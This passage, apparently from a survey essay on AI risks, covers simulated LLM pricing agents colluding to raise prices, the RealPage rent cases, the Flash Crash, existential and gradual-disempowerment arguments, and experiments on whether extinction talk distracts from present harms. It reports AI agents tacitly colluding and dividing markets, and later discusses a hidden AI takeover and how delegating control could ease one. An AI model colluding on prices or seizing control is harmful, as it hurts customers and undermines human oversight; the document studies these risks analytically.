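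Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. The size of the increase depended on seemingly harmless wording in the agents' instructions. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profit, and those agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and those agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price.

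The agents occasionally mentioned price wars in their notes, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether these notes affected their behaviour, the researchers returned to an earlier point in the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulation from there. The agent then set higher prices.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit-gain index was

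(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 / 11.46 ≈ 0.43.

The average price was about 22% above the competitive level. An index of 0.85, as in the Q-learning experiment, would mean a profit of about 32 in this market, 44% more than under competition. The newer model colluded less than the Q-learning programs did, but it took 300 periods instead of hundreds of thousands.

A shopkeeper who wanted to obey the law might not discover the collusion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

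Both agents in these experiments usually ran on the same model with the same instructions, which may make it easier for them to settle on a high price. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when sellers differ, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They called an agent patient if it was instructed to consider long-term profits.

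| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

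Collusion should therefore be harder to sustain in a busy online marketplace than between two petrol stations on the same road. Economists usually expect prices to fall with each additional seller, so the result for three agents is odd, and a reason not to rely too much on the exact figures.

Bichler and colleagues found that how a company connects a model to its shop can matter as much as the model. Agents that saw the full list of past prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. But agents that received summaries and updated their pricing plan only every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

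Competition between models may not bring prices down to the competitive level, even though a seller can gain customers by undercutting a rival that charges too much. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one with the lower price earned more, but both charged more than the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues saw something similar in some mixed pairs, where one agent held its price high and the other stayed just below it, so even the cheaper seller's customers paid more than the competitive price.

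Agents can also collude in other ways. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, a 2024 paper on sellers with several products, reports that the agents divided the market among themselves. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which agents that could communicate did so to collude.

These are all simulations, and companies have only recently begun to let language models set real prices. Fish and colleagues say that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. Nobody has yet published a study of such tools like the one on German petrol stations.

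### RealPage and shared data

The best-known legal dispute over pricing software involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and the US Department of Justice accused the company of collecting confidential data from many competing landlords and using it to help them all charge more. The programs in the experiments, by contrast, had different owners and saw only each other's prices.

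Economists compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a shorter article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the companies that adopt the software as the spokes, and these companies never have to talk to each other.

Private data can make collusion easier because it exposes secret discounts. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat for $1,600 a month but quietly gives a new tenant the first month free. The tenant pays an average of $1,467 a month over the year. Competitors who see only the advertisement don't know they have been undercut and can't respond, but a company that sees everyone's leases can. The experiment by Keppo and colleagues also suggests that data can help sellers collude, since prices fell when one seller had less market data than the other.

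The law is easier to apply to a hub than to independent programs. As Calvano and colleagues note, competition law usually targets explicit agreements. A landlord who sends data to RealPage has signed a contract that a court can examine, but no such contract exists between two programs that have learned to punish each other's price cuts.

Most of the American litigation has now ended in settlements. In May 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina approved an agreement between RealPage and the Department of Justice. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, the company may no longer use competitors' confidential data to help landlords set rents, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing. In October a judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million between tenants and landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps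 with nearly $360M to renters*). The tenants had originally sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators.

Several states and cities have brought their own claims. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. In September the District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords, as Monterose (2026) reports in *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

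Because the defendants settled, these cases didn't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Even a small effect could have cost tenants a great deal. If software raised a rent of $1,500 by 1%, the tenant would pay only $15 a month more, but across a million flats this would come to

$15 × 12 × 1,000,000 = $180 million a year.

Some states have also changed their laws. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bans software that gathers information from several landlords and recommends rents. RealPage challenged the ban in court as a restriction on speech. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits companies in any industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to follow the algorithm's recommendations.

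These measures deal with the hub and would do little about two sellers whose separate programs watch each other's public prices. Two shops that both ask ChatGPT what to charge are a harder case, because they share a supplier but may not share any private data.

### How selling spread in the Flash Crash

High prices harm customers gradually, but trading programs can do damage in minutes. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses in about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. The staff of the two American market regulators published a joint account that September, which describes roughly the following sequence:

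1. Prices were already falling because investors were worried about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future value of an index of large American companies. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as everybody had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
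2. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts. They soon began selling them again, often to each other. This increased the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold faster.
3. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
4. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the contracts began to recover.
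5. Many firms' programs had meanwhile stopped trading shares because prices were moving so strangely. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to roughly where they had been before the plunge.

The second step is a feedback loop like the one in which police patrols produce the crime figures that attract more patrols. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands ten times within a minute. Then

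contracts sold next minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + 10 × contracts sold this minute).

If the program starts by selling 900 contracts, it sells 1,710 in the next minute and 2,439 in the one after, with sales per minute approaching 9,000. If each contract changed hands 12 times instead, sales would keep growing until the fund had nothing left to sell. This can happen without any of the programs malfunctioning. The fund had previously made a sale of similar size using a method that also took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes.

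Not everyone accepts that the fund was the main cause. The futures exchange pointed out that the fund's sales were a small part of that day's trading. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which can mislead other traders about demand. American authorities said he had contributed to the crash. Whoever started the fall, the programs' reactions to one another made it much worse.

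### Traders that learn

The programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders that learn their own rules. These traders have private information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on this information, the price quickly reflects what they know and their advantage disappears. They would make more money as a group if they all held back, but each could gain by trading more than the others.

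The simulated traders learned to limit their trading without any agreement or communication. Dou and colleagues identify two reasons, which apply in different market conditions. The first resembles the punishment of price cuts: if the price moves unusually far, the traders react as though someone has traded too heavily and start trading heavily themselves.

The other reason is a bias in how the programs learn. Imagine a bold trade that makes $30 half the time and loses $10 the other half, for an average profit of $10, and a cautious trade that always makes $5. A program that tries the bold trade and loses may give it a low score and never try it again, so the score is never corrected. If the program wins the first time and scores the trade too highly, it will keep making the trade, and later results will correct the score. Programs therefore tend to abandon good but risky trades, and if they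 all do this, they all end up trading cautiously.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. This is partly an argument about a word, and other investors lose money whatever we call the behavior. But the objection has some force against the second mechanism, because Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, and programs that have merely learned badly aren't punishing anyone. The distinction also affects the remedy, since better learning methods might correct the bias but could make the programs better at punishing each other.

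The time programs need to learn is less of an obstacle in finance than in shops, because they can trade millions of times in a few days. But Calvano and colleagues point out that individual firms usually have less power over prices in financial markets. A simulation with a handful of informed traders may therefore exaggerate how easily they could jointly restrain their trading in a large market.

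### Would circuit breakers contain the next crash?

Financial authorities are more worried about AI systems that act alike. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from large economies, warned that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading more correlated. It also mentioned dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and models whose quality is hard to check. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading program might learn that it makes more money when markets are in trouble, and then act in ways that make trouble more likely.

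These warnings are about what could happen rather than what has happened. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board said that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI in finance and lacked data. It is some reassurance that there is no known market crash caused by AI, but authorities might not yet be able to recognise the conditions for one.

The main reply is that regulators have dealt with automated selling before. During the Flash Crash of 2010, a five-second pause in trading was enough to bring buyers back. American exchanges then introduced limits that pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly. They also tightened the rules for circuit breakers, which stop the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times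 in March 2020, during the panic over COVID-19, and the exchanges kept working.

This record is a good reason to doubt that a trading program could destroy the financial system by accident. But trading pauses don't always help. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered it twice in the first week, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities suspended it. A pause on one exchange may also cause trouble in other markets. When the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes in October 2016, a pause in currency futures trading seems to have made matters worse, because traders in the main currency market had been relying on futures prices.

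A pause works best when a price has fallen too low and buyers just need time to notice. In 2010, when shares in some large companies traded for a cent, plenty of people thought they were worth more. If most investors were selling because they relied on similar AI models, there might be few buyers even after a pause. Central banks could then lend money or buy assets, as they did in 2020, but they would have to work out what was happening while the programs kept trading.

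Circuit breakers also do nothing about collusion, because they respond to sudden price movements. If prices are too high because programs have learned not to compete, they may hardly move.

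## Whether many smaller harms can add up to an existential one

A flash crash, a biased hiring program and a misleading chatbot each do limited damage, and people usually recover from it. Some researchers think such harms could still combine into an existential catastrophe. If so, someone who works on fraud or unemployment may also be working on existential risk, and dividing the two subjects sharply is a mistake.

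### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. One, the decisive hypothesis, is that the catastrophe would happen abruptly, in a single very large event. The usual example is philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence, which kills everyone to make as many paper clips as possible.

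The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions come from many AI systems, none of which has to be superintelligent. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission of greenhouse gas matters much but the total does. She doesn't give either hypothesis a probability, but sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative one is less plausible.

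Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI assistants and fake recordings spread propaganda tailored to each person. People can no longer tell genuine documents, or even messages from friends, from forgeries.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
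3. Democratic and authoritarian governments alike watch their citizens constantly. People censor themselves and lose trust in institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications.
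6. Distrust and domestic crises prevent governments from responding together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The figures are part of the story, not forecasts. The story explains fairly well how a crisis could become very bad, but much less well why nobody could ever rebuild. Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but the trigger in the story is a simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents, which would be a catastrophe for a healthy society too. To judge how much the earlier harms contribute, you would have to compare the same attack with and without them.

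### When institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a quieter route, which needs no blackout or war. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
2. AI may become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
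3. Companies and states that go on relying on people will lose out to those that don't.
4. As institutions come to need people less, people lose leverage over them.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
6. Eventually people can't get their influence back.

People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more, though we hardly notice it because we have never lived without it.

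Workers have leverage over a government that relies on taxing their wages. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If a general strike stops half of all paid work for a year, the government loses $40 billion, or 40% of its revenue. Now suppose AI does most of the work, revenue has doubled to $200 billion, and only $20 billion comes from wages. The same strike costs the government $10 billion, or 5% of its revenue. The government can afford to be more generous to its citizens, but they have less leverage over it.

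Rulers also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces might not refuse, and a government with good enough surveillance could prevent protests.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may keep getting richer while they control less and less. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and people's income rises from 60 to 100, their income is up by two thirds, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 10%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which widespread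 use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford to live. The paper takes this pathway from an existing scenario, so it isn't independent evidence that this will happen.

### Which steps have evidence

There is good evidence that AI can take over particular tasks. Companies already use software to set prices, trade shares and screen job applicants, and AI agents can do much of the engineering in a research project. The argument requires much more than this, because people could move to other work, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may learn the new jobs too, which is possible but is a prediction about future systems.

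If AI were already making workers unnecessary, you would expect wages to be a shrinking share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at about 60% and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. Other measures show a fall of several percentage points since about 2000, but much of it came before modern language models, and economists also blame foreign competition and the growth of very large companies. So far, the data don't show the kind of change the argument depends on.

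They may not provide much warning either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI automates some tasks, then collapse before it has automated them all. If the model is right, rising wages today give little assurance that wages won't collapse later. But this also makes the model hard to test until the collapse begins.

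The idea that competition will force everyone to adopt AI is plausible for businesses that sell similar products. It is less convincing for courts, schools and hospitals, where, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, laws and habits slow adoption. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to overcome some of this resistance. A country that kept people in charge of its army might be weaker than one that put AI in charge.

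The best evidence about leverage comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups, and many are undemocratic. But researchers disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Pensioners are another possible counterexample to the argument. Most do no paid work and could not serve in an army, yet politicians in many democracies treat them very well because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. A supporter of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that human officials and soldiers still enforce election results. We have no example of a democracy in which hardly anybody was economically necessary.

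The evidence on culture is mostly about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for signs of situational disempowerment, which can occur when relying on AI distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own. Taking a chatbot's advice doesn't necessarily have this effect. The study describes gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues fear, as more permanent and structural. The two could be connected if teams of people and AI outcompeted everyone else because they were more efficient, even though their work no longer reflected the people's values, but this remains a conjecture.

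### Do the harms make each other worse?

The accumulative hypothesis is true only if some harms make others more likely or more damaging. Otherwise, even many harms together amount to no more than their sum.

Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of a long blackout and a 2% chance of a banking crisis. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both in one year is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004,

or one in 2,500. If a blackout raises the chance of a banking crisis that year to 25%, the chance of both is

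0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005,

or one in 200. To show that harms interact, then, a researcher has to show that one changes the odds or the severity of another. A long list of things that AI does badly won't do.

Some interactions of this kind are familiar. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which for decades protected its profits by spending money to influence politicians and public attitudes. A rich AI company could do the same. But the experiments on persuasion, hiring and pricing mostly studied one kind of harm at a time, so they can't show whether, for example, AI propaganda makes a financial crisis harder to manage.

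A remedy for one harm can also worsen another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. The policy would solve the economic problem but leave people with less power over the government. This seems one of their best points, since it applies even if the government means well. The loss of power is less worrying if citizens have other ways to make the government keep paying, such as independent courts.

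### Would societies adapt?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback through which societies repair damage and slow the process down. For example, people who lose their jobs or freedoms organise, strike and vote for other parties. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths rather than slide into the same global trap.

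The objection is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, and to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest but think AI could suppress it. A simple model shows what they and Jedlička disagree about. Measure damage to society on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that

damage next year = damage this year + new harm − repairs.

If new harm adds 6 points of damage a year and people repair a fifth of the existing damage, the total levels off at 30. But the damage may weaken the courts, newspapers and agencies that do the repairing. Suppose the share they repair falls steadily from a fifth when there is no damage to nothing when damage reaches 100. They can then repair at most 5 points a year. If new harm adds 4 points a year, damage settles at about 28, but if it adds 6, damage keeps growing until nothing works. Jedlička in effect thinks the share can rise as things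 get worse, because people fight back, in which case damage would level off below 30.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a small increase in harm could matter a great deal, and why the result depends on what happens to a society's ability to correct itself. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes how that ability could decline. In its account, institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then get out of practice and become less able to challenge the AI's decisions, until they can't challenge them at all. Each step is conceivable, but the chain is speculative and concerns a future after AGI, and the paper doesn't present evidence that institutions are following it.

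Institutions have so far corrected many harms, though often late. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal, but only after the tax authority had wrongly accused parents for more than a decade. American exchanges strengthened their safeguards after the Flash Crash, and several states have restricted rent-setting software.

Jedlička's own examples of resistance are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect on the machines' adoption. Hollywood writers did better when they went on strike in 2023 for protection from AI, but studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this kind of resistance works only while employers need the people who resist. Jedlička's best reply is that people can act on their fear of AI long before it can replace them. He thinks the resulting upheaval, which he calls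 a "social singularity", could redirect or stop the technology's development. He accepts that it might also be violent, or fail and leave the existing powers stronger.

### Serious decline or permanent loss?

Even a society that failed to adapt might only decline for a time. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread quickly, but not that the world can't recover from it. Global economic output had passed its 2019 level by 2021, and the connections that spread the disease also helped researchers and companies distribute vaccines.

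Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore makes a stronger case for a catastrophic risk than for an existential one. She also offers a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated harms lead only to a catastrophe. That version is easier to believe, and a war between nations without electricity would still be a catastrophe.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse, but it must be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two conditions. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Depending on AI does not by itself meet either condition. A patient may depend completely on a surgeon during an operation and still be able to choose another one next year.

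Whether smaller harms add up to an existential one depends mostly on whether the result is permanent. For much of history, most people had almost no say in how rulers governed them, and we don't usually call that an existential catastrophe, because their descendants gained more say. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why people wouldn't regain influence this time. Their strongest reason is that future rulers might not need human soldiers, officials and workers, as past rulers always did.

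That argument is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it applies only once automation is nearly complete. As long as people maintain the power stations and repair the robots, they can refuse to. The loss of control would also have to be global. Countries that kept people in charge could show others that it was possible, though Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would be those where people had given up the most control.

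Jedlička concedes that people could permanently lose control of AI even if they lived with it peacefully. He also warns against survivorship bias. Only societies that recovered can study their past recoveries, so a good record of recovery may make us too confident.

### Could anything refute the claim?

Disempowerment can look like prosperity when it is relative, and it looks like poverty when it is absolute. If both growth and decline can confirm the theory, it is hard to know what evidence would count against it. The accumulative hypothesis has a similar problem, because almost any harm involving AI could be one of the smaller disruptions. Kasirzadeh says that only critically significant harms matter but leaves setting the threshold to other work.

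She also discusses the objection that her model is too complex to be useful. She replies that society really is complex, and that researchers should look for warning signs and test the hypothesis with computer simulations. She is right that society is complex, but a complicated theory still has to predict what we should see. A simulation won't help much if the modeller chooses how strongly each harm affects the others, as the invented model of damage and repair shows.

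Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring labour's share of income, AI's share of GDP, how many major business decisions AI makes, and how well democratic processes still influence policy. If AI took over most office work and citizens could still remove governments and change laws as easily as before, that would be good evidence against the claim that their political influence depends on their labour. The theory would be much more plausible if politicians ignored voters more as wages shrank, and did so most in the countries with the most automation. It would also help if its supporters said in advance how large a change they expected, and by when.

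Without such tests, people can hold very different views with equal confidence. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. That estimate has no reference class either.

### What catastrophes share with everyday harms

Another argument for continuity is that large and small harms can have the same cause, whether or not small harms accumulate. Language models, for example, produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs because they learned from text containing both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give such shared causes as one reason that the field of AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a terrorist attack.

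They also think many catastrophic risks are "scaled up" versions of harms that researchers already study. A permanent dictatorship that came to power by using AI to undermine elections would be an extreme case of the damage to democracy that worries people now. If so, a researcher who understands misinformation may know something useful about such a catastrophe, and one who can explain what happens inside a model may be able to help reduce bias.

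Shared causes are a good reason for researchers to share methods, but they don't show that small harms turn into large ones. Colds and pandemic influenza spread in similar ways, so better ventilation helps against both, but no number of colds adds up to an influenza pandemic. Harms with the same cause may also need different remedies. A model could still underestimate how ill black patients are after bomb-making instructions were removed from its training data.

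An engineered pandemic is the clearest example of a catastrophe that doesn't have to build up from smaller harms. A small group with the right skills could release a virus in a country with honest newspapers, fair courts and plenty of jobs. Kasirzadeh includes AI-designed pathogens among the harms that build up in her scenario, but a sufficiently deadly and contagious one could cause an existential catastrophe without the others. The other harms could still make a pandemic worse. For example, people who no longer believe officials may refuse a vaccine, which makes society more vulnerable but doesn't change the chance that someone releases the virus.

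A sudden AI takeover need not result from everyday harms. The hidden takeover that Cotra fears could begin inside an AI company before the public notices anything wrong. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

But gradual change could make it easier for an AI to seize power. An AI trying to take over would have less to do if governments had already given it control of their armies and power grids because it ran them more cheaply. The gradual loss of influence would then have removed many of the obstacles to an existential catastrophe, even though it would not have been existential by itself, since people might have been able to reverse it.

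## Whether attention to extinction takes attention from present harms

Everyday harms and catastrophes may have some of the same causes, but the people who work on them need attention and support from the same journalists, donors and lawmakers. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, to which *Big bang, low bar* responds, called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Later that year Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a "ghost story" was being used to "hijack attention".

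The distraction claim, which these critics share, goes roughly like this:

1. People have only so much attention, money and lawmaking to give to AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes a growing share of it.
3. Without that talk, much of this share would have gone to present harms.
4. So present harms get less scrutiny, money or law than they otherwise would.

Critics rarely state the third step, but their conclusion depends on it. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles about AI a week, two on extinction and eight on present harms. After a famous scientist gives a warning, it publishes 30 a week, 20 on extinction and ten on present harms. Extinction's share has risen from 20% to 67%, but readers get two more articles about present harms than before, because the extra space came from sport or foreign news. If the newspaper had kept to ten articles and given six to extinction, coverage of present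 harms would have halved. Extinction's share rises in both cases, so the share alone doesn't show whether coverage of present harms fell.

### Are the warnings marketing?

People often combine the distraction claim with an accusation about motives. For example, in an October 2026 interview introduced in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that the heads of AI companies were presenting their products as all-knowing and superintelligent instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She also said they were lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

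Whether the companies' warnings distract anyone is a separate question from whether the warnings are sincere, because even a sincere warning can push other subjects out of the news. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, leaves the executives' beliefs aside and argues that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known ...".

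David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, also questions the companies' motives, calling their warnings regulatory capture, as the journalist Amrith Ramkumar explained in an interview on TPT. But Gebru wants courts and regulators to apply existing law to the companies, while Sacks belongs to a camp that wants them regulated as little as possible.

There are some reasons to be suspicious of AI companies' warnings about extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to end the world. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the companies were "amping up this rhetoric" because of the share sales and the defence contracts they want. But she also said they were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. If selling shares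 and not selling them both count as evidence that the warnings are marketing, it is hard to see what the companies could do that would count as evidence against it.

Some evidence counts against the view that warnings about AI's dangers are marketing. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings of September 2026. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the dangers of their products. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia and profits from AI as much as anybody, also plays down its dangers and has been arguing against a slowdown, according to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

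The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, so the most worried feel they have to resign before speaking. He thinks a company that wanted to spread the message wouldn't do this. His point is fair but not decisive, since a company might want its chief executive to give carefully worded warnings but not want a junior researcher to say on television that his colleagues are gambling with people's lives.

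In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that AI safety is a "psyop", or covert influence campaign, because they want AI to stay unregulated. He admits that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings about AI. Knowing who pays for each message is useful, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

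Narayanan and Kapoor complain that both sides overlook a third possibility, that the people giving the warnings are sincere but wrong. This seems the best reading of at least some of them. Marketing doesn't easily explain why a researcher would give up his job, though his sincerity doesn't make his forecast any more reliable. His sincerity also doesn't settle whether the warnings distract from present harms. That has to be judged by looking at what happens to those harms.

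### An experiment with headlines

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans.

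Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might confuse an outcome's probability with its severity, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

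If extinction talk distracts people, those who read about it should give lower ratings to immediate risks. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
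| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, and you accepted any result with a p-value below 0.05, you would still expect about

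69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

positive results by luck.

As intended, people who read the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In the first experiment, they also thought it more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. The only result that suggests distraction comes from the second experiment, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold for significance.

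That would be worrying on its own, but it didn't recur in the third experiment, where the rating rose slightly. The unadjusted p-value there was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40. The third result is therefore consistent with a small loss of concern, but a loss as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They also rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd, because few things could have more impact than the end of humanity. Perhaps some of them didn't take the scenario literally, in which case their ratings may not show what they would think if they came to believe it.

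### What the experiment leaves open

Someone who rates extinction eight out of ten can give biased hiring the same rating. But an editor with one front page, a foundation with $10 million or a committee with one free afternoon has to choose what to cover, fund or discuss. The distraction claim is about these choices, so people could rate present harms as highly as ever while editors and committees spent less time on them.

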